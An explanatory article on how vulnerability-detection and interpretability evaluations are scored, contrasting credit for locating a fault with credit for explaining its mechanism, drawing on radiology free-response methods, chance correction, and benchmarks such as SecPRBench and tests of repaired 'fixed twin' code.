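# Credit for the right place without the right explanation: how detection and interpretability evaluations are scored

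## Detection, location and mechanism: three things an evaluation can reward

In a fault-finding evaluation, a system searches for something the evaluator already knows is there, such as a security bug in a program, a tumour in an X-ray, the first wrong step in a proof, or the part of a neural network that produces some behaviour. The evaluator then compares the system's report with the known answer. Some evaluations require only a yes or no. Many require only a location, such as a file, a line or a region of an image, and a smaller number also require an explanation of what goes wrong there. If an evaluation rewards only location, it can be a serious mistake to take a high score as a sign that the system understands the faults it finds.

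Suppose a small server receives messages over a network. Its function `read_packet` reserves 64 bytes of memory for a message, reads the length the sender declared, and copies that many bytes into the reserved space. The program never checks that the declared length is at most 64 bytes. If a sender declares and sends 200 bytes, the last 136 overwrite whatever the program stores after the reserved space.

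Three reviewers look at the same program. One writes that it is unsafe. Another writes that the fault is in `read_packet`. The third writes that when a packet's declared length is above 64, the copy in `read_packet` overruns its buffer, because the code never checks the declared length against the buffer size.

All of them are right, but about different things. *Detection* means saying that something is wrong, without saying where or what. *Localization* means naming the place. The *mechanism* is the causal account, which here has a trigger (the long declared length), an unsafe operation (the copy) and a missing check that lets the trigger lead to the unsafe operation.

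A reviewer can succeed at one of these and fail at the next. One reviewer might call the server unsafe but blame its logging function, which is harmless. Another might pick out `read_packet` but claim that it never releases its memory, so that the server slowly runs out. If the function does release its memory, a programmer who trusted this report would go to the right place, leave the overflow there, and add a new bug by releasing the same memory twice.

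Explaining a vulnerability implies its location more strongly than the reverse, since anyone who explains which copy overflows has more or less said where it is. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) base their scoring on this relationship. Their SecPRBench benchmark gives AI agents real code changes that introduced a vulnerability. A finding earns credit if it explains what triggers the failure, which operation becomes unsafe and which security condition breaks, even if it cites different lines from the reference answer. A generic warning about bounds earns no credit, even when it is attached to exactly the right call.

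Engineers made similar distinctions long before anyone tested language models. *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, a glossary from the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC) that Isermann and Ballé published in 1997, separates fault detection from fault isolation, which adds the fault's kind and location, and from fault diagnosis, which also adds its size. The glossary puts kind and location into a single step, although one can be right without the other, as in `read_packet`. *X-LocVul* (2026), an audit of vulnerability finding in C and C++ code, keeps them separate by measuring detection, line localization and root-cause explanation in different experiments. It gives no combined end-to-end figure because the experiments do not share one set of samples.

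### Why evaluators score the place

Scoring a location is very cheap because a short script can do it. Developers who fix a bug leave a record of the files and lines they changed, and the script checks a system's answer against that record. Two evaluators who run the script will get the same score. An explanation has to be judged by an expert, who is slow and expensive, or by a language model, which makes mistakes.

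Parnin and Orso (2011), in *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?*, divided debugging into fault localization, fault understanding and fault correction, and observed that most research on automated debugging tools measured only the first. This gave researchers objective data and a common basis for comparing tools, but it also assumed "perfect bug understanding", that a developer who sees the faulty statement will at once understand what is wrong with it. To test such assumptions, they gave 34 graduate students two debugging tasks, with and without a tool that ranked statements by how likely they were to be faulty. The tool made the more experienced participants faster on an easy task but did not help them on a harder one. Most participants searched the ranked list for statements that fitted a hunch about the fault instead of reading down it in order.

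*How Helpful Are Automated Debugging Tools?* concludes from the same study that developers needed some explanation or context before they could recognize a defect in the line the tool had shown them, and that they fixed the same bug in different places. The "right place" in an answer key is therefore partly a record of where one developer chose to make the repair.

### Radiology and the right answer for the wrong reason

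Researchers adopted location scoring partly for convenience, but in radiology they adopted it as a stricter test, to stop readers from earning credit by accident.

In the older method, receiver operating characteristic (ROC) analysis, the reader gives each image a single rating for how likely it is to show disease. The analyst then plots the share of diseased images called positive against the share of healthy images called positive at every possible cut-off. Starr, Metz, Lusted and colleagues (1975) pointed out in *Visual detection and localization of radiographic images* that this method credits readers with a true positive whenever a film they called positive contains a signal anywhere. The measured true-positive rate can change if the reader must also identify the correct location.

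Suppose a radiologist misses a tumour in one corner of a mammogram and mistakes a harmless shadow in the opposite corner for cancer. ROC analysis counts the image as a perfect true positive because the two errors "cancel" each other, as Chakraborty (2013) puts it in *A Brief History of Free-Response Receiver Operating Characteristic Paradigm Data Analysis*.

Two methods close this loophole. In localization ROC (LROC), the reader gives each image one rating and marks its single most suspicious spot, even if the image looks clean. In free-response ROC (FROC), the reader marks and rates every spot that seems worth reporting, possibly none. The free-response idea came from hearing research. In 1961, Egan and colleagues had listeners press a button whenever they heard a tone in noise. Chakraborty's book chapter *The FROC paradigm* describes how Bunch and colleagues applied the idea to X-ray images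 in the 1970s. They drilled 10 to 20 small holes at random positions in each of ten Teflon sheets, covered the sheets with plastic to make the holes harder to see, and X-rayed them. Observers marked every hole they thought they saw, and a mark counted only if it fell within about a millimetre of a real hole.

The resulting curve plots the fraction of lesions found against the number of false marks per image. That number can exceed one, so a reader who marks many spots on the film will hit more lesions, but the curve will also show the extra false marks.

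Evaluators still have to decide how close a mark must be to count as correct. For a round lesion 10 mm across, Chakraborty's chapter suggests accepting any mark within 10 mm of the centre, and otherwise recommends clinical common sense over a rigid rule. The choice can change the score a lot. In *Finding cancer in mammograms*, Carrigan, Wardle and Rich (2018) showed twelve experienced readers mammograms for a quarter of a second or a full second, asked whether each one held a mass, and then asked them to click on it. In dense breast tissue seen for a quarter of a second, readers who had correctly reported a mass clicked on it 10.8% of the time. When the researchers widened the acceptable region to allow for imprecise clicks, the figure rose to 20.4%. The chance rate, the score for random clicks on breast tissue, also rose, from 4.4% to 9.1%.

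Studies by Evans and colleagues suggested that radiologists can sense an abnormality at a glance without knowing where it is. Carrigan and colleagues later concluded from their experiment that imprecise clicks, distracting tissue and lucky "yes" answers could explain most apparent cases of detection without localization, though perhaps not all. A right verdict with a wrong location therefore sometimes results from where the experimenter draws the boundary for a correct click.

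A reader can also mark the right place for the wrong reason. In *Spatial Localization Accuracy of Radiologists in Free-Response Studies*, Chakraborty, Yoon and Mello-Thoms (2007) distinguished marks made because the reader saw the lesion from marks made because the reader saw normal tissue that looked like one. A mark of the second kind still counts as a hit if the tissue is close enough to a real lesion. Their statistical method estimates how many marks of each kind a data set contains, but it cannot identify which marks are which. Some trials require more than a mark. In *Dual-energy contrast-enhanced digital mammography*, a reader had to mark the correct quadrant and describe a type of finding consistent with the true one. This test is stricter, although the reader still provides only a label, not a cause.

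### What a location score adds up

Any location score is the sum of two parts:

P(right place) = P(right place and right mechanism) + P(right place and wrong mechanism)

"Wrong mechanism" here includes explanations that are missing or too vague to test. If two tools each name the faulty function in 60 of 100 programs, but one correctly explains 55 of those faults and the other 15, their location scores are the same. Someone has to read the explanations to find the difference.

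A large share of credited answers can have the wrong mechanism. *Beyond True or False* (2026) examined a related problem, where language models correctly judge code to be vulnerable or safe but reason incorrectly. Across ten models, 725 of 2,394 correct verdicts (30.3%) rested on incorrect reasoning. The models did not have to name a location, so the figure does not carry over directly to location scores, but it is a rough indication of how often a right answer comes with a wrong reason.

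Evaluators have a standard remedy for one kind of undeserved credit. Suppose a system truly knows the place for a share *k* of the items and guesses blindly on the rest, hitting with probability *c*, the chance rate. Its observed score will be p = k + (1 − k)c. Solving for *k* gives the chance-corrected score:

k = (p − c) / (1 − c)

If each program has five functions, exactly one is faulty, and the system names one, blind guessing scores 20% on average. A system that scores 60% then has a corrected score of (0.60 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.50. This matches a system that identifies the faulty function in 50 of 100 programs and guesses on the other 50, getting 10 of those right by luck.

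Examiners do the same calculation on multiple-choice tests when they subtract a fraction of the wrong answers from the right ones, as Frary explains in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*. With five options per question, 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones give a score of 60 − 40/4 = 50.

The value of *c* has to fit the rules of the test. If the system may name two functions and needs only one match, blind guessing scores 40%, and the corrected score for the same 60% falls to 33%. For the mammograms in dense tissue, the formula lowers 10.8% to about 7% and 20.4% to about 12%. The higher score with the wider region therefore reflects some real knowledge of location as well as extra luck.

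Formula scoring assumes that a system either knows the answer or guesses blindly. Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called this assumption "usually totally implausible" for people taking an exam. Most examinees can rule out an option or two, and in Frary's account of formula scoring, the advice is to guess whenever they can do so.

A bug-finding system can do the same. Suppose it has learned that functions which copy network data are often at fault. It therefore rules out three of the five functions and picks at random between the remaining two. It will score 50%, and the formula will give it (0.50 − 0.20) / 0.80, or 37.5%. The system had information about where bugs tend to occur but none about what was wrong in this program, and the correction cannot subtract the credit earned from that general pattern.

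### Four routes to an uncomprehending hit

The formula corrects only for random luck. After the correction, an evaluator knows roughly how many hits were lucky, but not which ones.

Code that looks suspicious is harder to deal with. `read_packet` copies untrusted data into a fixed-size buffer, and a reviewer who has seen many overflows may flag it on sight. File names can also prompt a correct guess. *What File-Level Hits Hide in Bug Localization* (2026) tested the language model Qwen2.5-14B on 300 software issues from SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports paired with their fixes. The model picked a correct file for 62% of the issues when it saw the original file paths, and for 42% when it saw aliases instead. About a third of its hits depended on what the files were called. Some of that is legitimate, since human programmers also use file names to decide where to look, but a name can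 lead a system to the correct file before it has identified the defect.

The names might also have prompted the model to recall the bug from its training data, which is a separate route to the right location. Many benchmarks draw on public bugs whose reports, patches and discussions may be in that data. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) describes a direct test for such recall. The researchers gave models the identifier of a benchmark problem and a few fragments of its description, then released further fragments round by round, without ever showing the code. They recorded whether a model could name the affected files, state the logic of the repair, or reproduce parts of the patch. Asking for an explanation will not expose this route, unlike the others, because a system that remembers the advisory for `read_packet` can recite the mechanism along with the location.

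Finally, a report may describe a different real fault nearby. Suppose `read_packet` also fails to release its memory when a connection drops halfway through a message. A report of that leak would be accurate and useful but would miss the overflow that the evaluator planted or selected as the target. A scorer who checks only the function name would still count it as a hit. Chen, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, guard against this in MalPR-Bench, a test of security review with 89 malicious code changes and 50 harmless ones. Before any system runs, they list the descriptions of the mechanism they will accept for each case and the other security findings that will earn no credit.

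An evaluation can withhold credit for a report without counting it as a false alarm. Yang and colleagues make this point about their own benchmark, whose answer key does not list every vulnerability in a change. In 68% of the misses on that benchmark, the agent had reported on a file that contained the flaw but argued for a different mechanism.

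## Reviewing code changes: the right file with the wrong bug

Developers build software through small changes, and a colleague reviews each one for problems before it is merged. Several companies now offer AI agents that do the security part of this review. The change shows an agent roughly where to look, so the hard part is mostly working out what is wrong there.

SecPRBench, the benchmark behind the 68% figure, contains 265 changes that each introduced a vulnerability into one of nine widely used open-source projects, including Firefox, OpenSSL and SQLite. Yang and colleagues collected these changes as the developers originally made them. Most earlier benchmarks of this kind undo all or part of a later repair, so the resulting change centres on exactly the code that the repair touched. Real changes also include any unrelated edits the developer made at the time, and the median one in SecPRBench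 touches four files and 173 lines.

The agent gets the change, the developer's message describing it, and a copy of the whole codebase to search and read. It has no access to the project's history, the later fix, the security report or the web. It can work for up to an hour and submit any number of findings, including none.

Security advisories usually name the change that fixed a bug but not the one that caused it. A language model agent therefore traced each bug back to a suspected cause among the earlier changes. To test each suspect, the researchers ran an input that triggers the bug on three versions of the program: the one before the suspect change, the one after it, and the one after it with the later fix added. The failure had to occur only on the second version. Unrelated crashes and failed builds did not count.

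Mechanical checks, mostly of this kind, settled 217 cases. Reviewers decided the other 48 from the source code and whatever test runs they had. In one Firefox case, two parts of the browser could read and write the same text at the same time. A memory-error detector reported nothing when the browser ran the relevant code, and the reviewers recognized the flaw by comparing the source with the fix.

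The agent that traced the bugs also drafted the reference explanation for each one, and the researchers did not check all of these explanations by hand. The benchmark therefore provides stronger evidence that a bug exists than that its reference explanation is complete.

### One table, two numbers

A case from Wasmtime shows what an agent has to explain. Wasmtime lets a "guest" program in the WebAssembly format run safely inside a "host". Guests store references in tables, which they can define themselves or import. Wasmtime numbers these tables in two ways. The module-level number counts every table, starting with the imported ones, and the defined-table number counts only those the guest defines.

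According to the US National Vulnerability Database (*CVE-2026-34946 Detail*), a refactoring changed how compiled code referred to tables, but the developers forgot to update Winch, one of Wasmtime's compilers. The code behind the `table.fill` instruction now expected a defined-table number, while Winch still supplied a module-level one.

Suppose a guest imports one table and defines another. At module level, the imported table is number 0 and the guest's own table is number 1, but among defined tables only, the guest's own table is number 0. If the guest tries to fill its own table, Winch passes the number 1, the runtime looks for a second defined table that does not exist, and the host crashes. If the guest tries to fill the imported table, Winch passes 0 and the runtime overwrites the guest's own table. The database entry lists both outcomes.

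SecPRBench credits a finding if it connects the mismatched numbering to an access to the wrong table, even without a working attack. A general warning that the index in this call may be out of bounds earns no credit, although it identifies the correct call and resembles one of the symptoms. A developer who believed the warning might add a range check. That could prevent the crash, but the 0 in the second example is within range, so the guest would still overwrite the wrong table.

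### The judge's three steps

No script can tell these two findings apart, so Yang and colleagues use a judge model, Claude Opus 5.5, with its tools switched off. The judge receives the reference explanation, the relevant locations, the agent's findings and an excerpt of the change.

The judge first writes down three to six conditions that distinguish the target from nearby bugs. For the `read_packet` overflow, these might be that the sender controls the length, that the copy uses this length, and that nothing compares it with 64. The judge then checks whether at least one finding meets the conditions. A report of the memory leak in `read_packet` would not. Finally, the judge confirms that the bug is still present in the code under review and that no repair or bounds check prevents it. Agents often write nearly the same finding whether or not someone has already fixed the bug, so SecPRBench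 also includes a repaired version of every change, called its fixed twin.

Two bugs in curl, a program for transferring data, show how the judge, Opus 5.5, decides whether to give credit. In one, clearing a setting leaves the old value in place because the new code has no branch for clearing it. An agent described this correctly but called the result a dangling pointer, which is a pointer to memory the program has already released, and cited a different function from the one in the reference. The judge gave credit because the causal explanation was the same. A scorer who compared locations or bug categories might have refused it.

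The other bug really is a dangling pointer. A nine-line change leaves a request pointing into memory that the program frees along with the connection. The model GLM 5.3 noticed that the connection owned this memory, but concluded that the program was leaking it and that the pointer was only a future hazard. The judge, Opus 5.5, gave this answer no credit, though an older judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, would have.

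### How reliable the verdicts are

Yang and colleagues had both judges grade the same 2,143 non-empty reports, and the two agreed on 96.9% of them. The researchers also reviewed 50 verdicts with help from a language model. They sided with both judges on all 25 randomly chosen agreements. On 25 selected disagreements, they sided with Opus 5.5 in 21 cases and with Sonnet 4.6 in four.

These checks make it unlikely that the results depend on which of the two models judged. Opus 5.5 was also one of the models under test, but switching judges changed only seven verdicts on its reports, raising four and lowering three.

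These checks do not show how often the verdicts are right. Both judges come from Anthropic and worked from the same references, so an incomplete reference could lead them to the same wrong verdict. The sample of 25 agreements is also small. If the judges were jointly wrong about one report in nine, a random sample of that size would still contain no errors about one time in twenty.

In *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026) had models record each memory operation in a fixed format so that a program could check the record for gaps and contradictions. A judge model assessed the same models' free-form reasoning as a whole, and found no error in 86.8% of the cases where the program found one. The judge had no written criteria for the particular bug, so this figure does not transfer to SecPRBench. The result is still a reason for caution about judge models in general,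 because they can easily accept an explanation when each part of it sounds right.

### Rescoring the agents by location

The eight models explained between 32.5% and 78.1% of the target flaws. They missed 779 targets in all, counting each model's misses separately. In 68% of these misses, the model had the right file but the wrong mechanism.

Yang and colleagues break the misses down by agent, which allows a rough estimate of what each would have scored under location credit. MiniMax M3, for example, explained 86 flaws and reported something else in the right file for another 110. Location credit would give it 196 out of 265, or 74.0%. This assumes that the findings the judge accepted were also in a correct file, which the benchmark does not require.

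| Agent | Explained the flaw | Right file, other mechanism | Mechanism credit | Location credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 207 | 46 | 78.1% | 95.5% |
| GPT-6 sol | 202 | 39 | 76.2% | 90.9% |
| GLM 5.3 | 198 | 62 | 74.7% | 98.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 196 | 58 | 74.0% | 95.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 157 | 82 | 59.2% | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 148 | 63 | 55.8% | 79.6% |
| GPT-6 luna | 147 | 66 | 55.5% | 80.4% |
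| MiniMax M3 | 86 | 110 | 32.5% | 74.0% |

Location credit would shrink the gap between the best and worst agents from 46 points to 24. It would also move GLM 5.3 from third place to first, though the order of the top four under mechanism credit means little because they are statistically tied. Claude Sonnet 5's share of flaws explained was 17 percentage points lower than GPT-6 sol's, but the two would score almost the same under location credit. More than half of MiniMax M3's location score would come from reports about something other than the target flaw.

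Location credit is so easy to earn here partly because the change under review almost always includes a file that contains the flaw. Each extra finding is another chance to name that file, so agents that submit nothing when unsure miss some of these chances. GPT-5.6 sol and GPT-6 luna submitted no findings in about a third of their misses, whereas GLM 5.3 almost always submitted something.

Requiring reports to name a function involved in the flaw would remove only some of this unearned credit, because about half of the reports with the right file and the wrong mechanism also name such a function. The pooled score for all eight agents is 63% when credit requires the right mechanism. It would be roughly 76% if naming the function were enough, and 88% if naming the file were enough. Scoring by file would also give credit to 75% of the agents' reviews of the repaired changes, which no longer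 contain the target flaw.

Mechanism credit requires a finding to explain the flaw, but submitting more findings still gives an agent more attempts to do so. When Opus 5.5 ran inside a security-focused program from Anthropic, it explained 81.5% of the flaws, compared with 73.8% for ordinary review of the same 260 changes. It also submitted 8.4 findings per change instead of 2.5. A developer who read only the first finding in each report would probably have gained little, since that finding was right in at most 54.6% of cases under either setup.

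Agents were less likely to explain flaws that spread across the codebase. They explained 69.6% of flaws involving a single file but only 38.5% of those involving five or more. The Wasmtime bug is hard for a similar reason, because the outdated caller in Winch is in code the developer did not touch.

*From Verdict to Diagnosis* reports the same difficulty for CodeRabbit, a commercial review tool, on 31 malicious changes. CodeRabbit blocked 24 of them but identified the target flaw in only 16. In seven of the 31, the evidence for the flaw lay outside the files that the change touched, and CodeRabbit identified none of those flaws. When the flaw was a missing check rather than a faulty line, it blocked nine of 14 changes and identified the flaw in three. In one blocked change, an attacker could reach another project's data because the code never checked who owned it. CodeRabbit instead flagged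 how the program displayed secrets, and fixing that would have left the data exposed.

### When the other bug is real

Because the answer key is incomplete, an agent can find a real vulnerability and get no credit for it. *DREA* (2026), which tests a system for finding vulnerabilities in whole codebases, is equally strict. It counts an explanation as inaccurate if the explanation describes a plausible vulnerability other than the documented one.

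Yang and colleagues answer that SecPRBench measures how often agents find the one known flaw in each change, not how many of their findings are true. They also published the reports and verdicts so others can regrade them.

This is a good defence of the recall figures, because an agent that reports another real bug has still missed the target and was free to report both. It is a weaker defence of the paper's claim that most misses are "misdiagnoses". That word fits an agent that looked at the target and misunderstood it, but not one that found a different real bug. The researchers did not recheck the rejected findings behind the 68%, and their audit did not test whether the neighbouring bugs were real.

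On the nine-line curl change, four agents reported a leak and three reported a logic error, which looks like several wrong explanations of the same bug. But on a SQLite bug, Opus 5.5 discussed the same memory allocation as the reference and described a problem in a different loop, which could be a separate bug. The 68% is therefore good evidence that agents often report the wrong bug in the right file, but weaker evidence of how often they misunderstood the code.

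### Single functions and single statements

Researchers have found a similar gap when they ask a model whether a single function is vulnerable. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Enhancing the Vulnerability Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, tested ten models on 114 real samples, each with the function's surrounding code. The models were GPT-3.5, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4, all older than the models in SecPRBench. GPT-5 compared each explanation with a reference report on the bug. In 36.4% of the correct verdicts, the reasoning was wrong or irrelevant.

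The researchers checked 200 of the explanations that GPT-5 had rejected and found that it had wrongly rejected 3% of them. They did not report a similar check of the explanations it accepted, so the true share of flawed reasoning could be higher if GPT-5 was sometimes too lenient.

Lu and colleagues also tested whether the models were following the logic of the code or reacting to its appearance. They took small artificial programs with known flaws and rewrote the code around the critical lines without changing what it did. With a basic prompt, the models' average reasoning score, which combines missed flaws and false alarms on a 100-point scale, fell by 26.7 points. The score should have fallen much less if the models had traced the causes of the flaws.

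Newer models have not closed this gap. Hu and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5 and models from the Gemma, GLM, Llama, Nemotron and Qwen families. Each type of error in the reasoning records was about as common behind correct verdicts as behind incorrect ones, differing by at most five percentage points. For example, the conclusion was inconsistent with the model's own analysis in 64% of the records behind correct verdicts and 59% of those behind incorrect ones. Some of the errors they count are bookkeeping mistakes, such as leaving out a variable, and a record with one of these could still describe the bug properly. Even so, a correct verdict was almost no indication that the reasoning behind it was sound.

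The gap nearly disappears when a system must identify the exact statement an attacker could exploit. In *SBVUL*, Pinzger, Stengg and colleagues (2026) built a system that proposes suspicious statements in a function and then investigates each one before confirming it. They ran it with Qwen 3.8, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 200 vulnerable functions and their repaired versions, and scored the statement and the explanation separately.

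They also wrote a new answer key, because the lines that a repair changes are often not the dangerous ones. A typical repair adds a check above an unsafe copy and leaves the copy itself unchanged. In 113 of the 200 functions, the repair changed none of the exploitable statements.

With Opus 5.5 at its highest effort setting, the system correctly confirmed an exploitable statement in 74% of the vulnerable functions, and in 73% the judge model also accepted its explanation. Across all the models, the judge accepted between 94% and 99% of the explanations attached to a correct statement. The rate is probably this high partly because a single statement, such as an unchecked copy, has fewer possible bugs than a whole file. The system also investigated each statement before confirming it, which may have removed some of the poorer explanations.

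In each configuration, between 30 and 84 further findings gave the right cause but cited a different line. A scorer who checked only the line would have rejected them all.

A model could also give an accepted explanation of a bug yet fail to tell when the bug was gone. The system confirmed at least one exploitable statement in 23% to 61% of the repaired functions, depending on the model. Opus 5.5 judged both versions correctly in 84 of the 200 pairs, and in 73 of those it had also identified a correct statement and explained it. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had done so in 42 of the 59 pairs it judged correctly.

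## The Mythos bugs: what remains after the location is given away

A code change narrows the search for a bug to a few files. In spring 2026 several researchers went further and gave models the vulnerable function or file itself, which left the models little to do except explain the flaw. They were responding to Anthropic's April 7 announcement of a model called Claude Mythos Preview. The company said Mythos had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers, and gave only selected organizations access to it. The bugs Anthropic highlighted included a 17-year-old one in FreeBSD and a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, both operating systems.

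### Eight models and one function

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort, the founder of the security company AISLE, tested whether small, cheap models could recognize the same bugs. He took the vulnerable function out of FreeBSD and gave it to eight models, each in a single prompt with no tools. He told them that the function handles credentials from the network and that the credentials' stated length comes from the incoming message. All eight reported the flaw, including one that costs $0.11 per million tokens.

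The flaw closely resembles the one in `read_packet`. The function builds a header in a 128-byte buffer and then copies the credentials after it without checking that they fit. The prompt had therefore supplied the location and most of the trigger, and the models had to identify the unsafe copy and the missing check. Seven calculated that the header left 96 bytes free, while DeepSeek R1 calculated 88. Fort considers 88 more precise, but the repaired function he tested later allows up to 96 bytes, which would be unsafe if only 88 were free. Both figures fit the same explanation of the bug, so a scorer has little reason to make credit depend on which one a model gives.

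Location credit would be meaningless in this test because the prompt contains only one function. The chance rate for naming the right function is 100%, so the correction for guessing would divide by zero.

AISLE sells a system that finds and fixes vulnerabilities using a variety of models, and Fort concluded that the system around a model matters more than the model. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a review by a security tester, points out that this conclusion is convenient for AISLE. The review adds that Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert who cited the result when he called Mythos hype, appears to be an adviser to the company. Some of the press also took the result as a blow to Mythos, as in The Decoder's article *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*.

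The review's main objection is that many commentators took the result to mean that a cheap model could find these bugs in a large codebase, which the experiment did not test. Fort had made a similar point in his original post, warning that the prompts often contained hints and that the scores were an upper bound on what the models would achieve if they searched on their own.

### The repaired function

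After the post appeared, a reader named Chase Brower gave one of the models, GPT-OSS-20b, the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a vulnerability. Fort called this a fair test and ran his models on both versions. Six of them completed three runs on each version.

| Model | Right on the vulnerable function | Right on the repaired function |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
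| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The models were right in all 18 runs on the vulnerable function, but raised false alarms in 12 of 18 runs on the repaired one.

The repaired function is a fixed twin, like those in SecPRBench, with an added length check. A model that reports an overflow because the check is missing should stop once the check is there. GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 never stopped, so their verdicts did not distinguish the two versions. Those verdicts must have depended on something the versions share, such as the copy from the network into a small buffer, or on the prompt, which Fort thinks probably encouraged the models to find something.

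Reading the original explanations would not have exposed this problem. "The function never checks the length" correctly describes the vulnerable version, so a judge should accept it. But a model can write that sentence either because it looked for a check and found none, or because the sentence usually accompanies similar code. Testing the model on the fixed version, where the sentence is false, separates these possibilities.

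The value of a report depends on how often a system reports each version. If it reports a share *v* of vulnerable functions and a share *f* of their fixed twins, then in a collection with equal numbers of both:

P(vulnerable | report) = v / (v + f)

For the six models together, *v* is 1 and *f* is 12/18, so a report from one of them, picked at random, should raise a programmer's estimate that this function is vulnerable from 50% to only 60%. A report from one of the three models that always reported a flaw should leave the estimate at 50%.

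The difference *v* − *f* is another useful measure: it is 0 for a system whose reports are unrelated to the fault and 1 for a perfect one. A system cannot raise it just by reporting more or less often at random. For the six models it is 0.33.

Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it. A model that raises false alarms 60% of the time will still judge the repaired code correctly three times in a row about 6% of the time. A model might also pass by treating any length check as a sign of safety, without working out whether the limit is low enough. An evaluator could catch that with a third version of the code in which the check allows too many bytes.

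A model that succeeds on one pair of functions may still fail on other code. Fort had also tested models on a short web program that appears to put a user's text into a database command but discards it. GPT-OSS-120b, the only model with a perfect record on both FreeBSD versions, called this harmless program critically vulnerable.

Some evaluators run the repaired program to check a model's answer. In the benchmark CyberGym, a model receives a description of an old bug and has to make the program crash. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the crash counts only if it does not also occur on the repaired program, which rules out crashes caused by other bugs. Epoch AI suspects the instructions do not make this restriction clear enough, in which case some models may lose credit for triggering a different bug.

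After reviewing the public evidence, Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding bugs probably lies mainly in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better. AISLE's original test contained no repaired code, so it could not have shown an advantage in avoiding false alarms.

### Noticing a repair and rejecting it

The false alarms on the repaired FreeBSD function often included an argument about the new check, most commonly that the length might be negative and pass it. The program stores the length as an unsigned number, which cannot be negative, but the declaration of its type is in another file, outside the isolated function. Fort points out that the argument would fail even if the length were signed, because C would convert a negative length to a very large positive number for this comparison, and the check would reject it.

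The models that made this argument had evidently seen the repair. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, found that this is common. Their framework, CORRECT, contains 2,000 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions, with the surrounding code needed to understand them, such as the other functions they call. They tested 13 models on 400 of the pairs and used GPT-4o to judge the explanations. A model earned credit on a vulnerable function only if its explanation included the root cause, and a report on a repaired function counted as a false alarm only if it described the flaw the developers had fixed.

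When the models saw isolated functions and gave only a verdict, about 50% to 55% of their reports were right, roughly the rate expected from guessing. With the surrounding code and the new scoring rules, the figure for the best models rose to nearly 80%. Li and colleagues credit the added context, but the scoring also changed, and ignoring complaints about other flaws would by itself remove some false alarms. The models still missed more than half of the vulnerabilities, and the best of them, DeepSeek-R1, was right about both versions in only 37% of pairs.

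To find out why models reject repaired code, the researchers read 37 false alarms from DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3. In eight of them, the explanation never mentioned the repair. In the other 29, the model discussed the repair but wrongly decided that it was inadequate. R1, which reasons at length before it answers, overlooked the repair in two of its 21 false alarms, compared with six of V3's 16. In another six of R1's false alarms, the model reached the right answer and then changed it.

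The sample probably understates how often models overlook a repair. It includes only cases in which one of the two models was right, so it leaves out any repair that both missed. The prompts also marked the lines relevant to the known flaw, which drew attention to where the repair was.

Even so, these cases show that a model can notice the change in the fixed version and still report the bug. The verdict is useless to a developer either way, because the bug is gone. But a researcher who wants to improve the model has to read its explanation of the fixed version to find out whether it missed the added check or misunderstood it.

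### Learning what vulnerable functions look like

Models trained specifically to detect vulnerabilities can do even worse on repaired code. In *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (2026), Huang, Sun and colleagues used their TrapEval framework to train five small open models on vulnerable functions mixed with unrelated harmless ones. On new examples of the same mixture, detectors that gave only a verdict flagged 80% to 85% of the vulnerable functions and 22% to 30% of the harmless ones. When the researchers replaced the unrelated functions with repaired versions of the vulnerable ones, the detectors flagged about 97% of the vulnerable functions and 94% to 95% of the repaired ones.

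This is probably because they had learned what kind of function tends to be vulnerable, and a function that parses untrusted files is still that kind of function after someone fixes the bug.

The detectors may also have memorized some of the vulnerable functions. Both tests drew on the same collection of these functions, yet the detectors caught many more of them in the second test. This could happen if the researchers split the two data sets into training and test portions separately, since the detectors would then have trained on many of the vulnerable functions in the second test. They might have flagged a repaired function because they had memorized its vulnerable version.

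Huang and colleagues also trained detectors to write out their reasoning, and trained others on the repaired versions from the start. The table gives the range of results across the five models for telling vulnerable functions from repaired ones.

| Harmless examples in training | Output | Flagged when vulnerable | Flagged when repaired | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated functions | Verdict only | 97–98% | 94–95% | 2–3 points |
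| Unrelated functions | Reasoning and verdict | 46–69% | 40–65% | 3–6 points |
| Repaired versions | Verdict only | 57–78% | 46–68% | 5–11 points |
| Repaired versions | Reasoning and verdict | 46–60% | 41–54% | 3–7 points |

Detectors trained on unrelated functions raised far fewer false alarms when they wrote out their reasoning, but mostly because they flagged fewer functions overall, both vulnerable and repaired. Training on repaired versions helped more, though the best detector still flagged vulnerable functions only 11 points more often than repaired ones.

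Faulty labels probably account for some of this poor performance. Huang and colleagues say only that the labels in their source collections are more than 50% accurate. If a function labelled vulnerable was never vulnerable, even a perfect detector would lose a point for giving both versions the same verdict.

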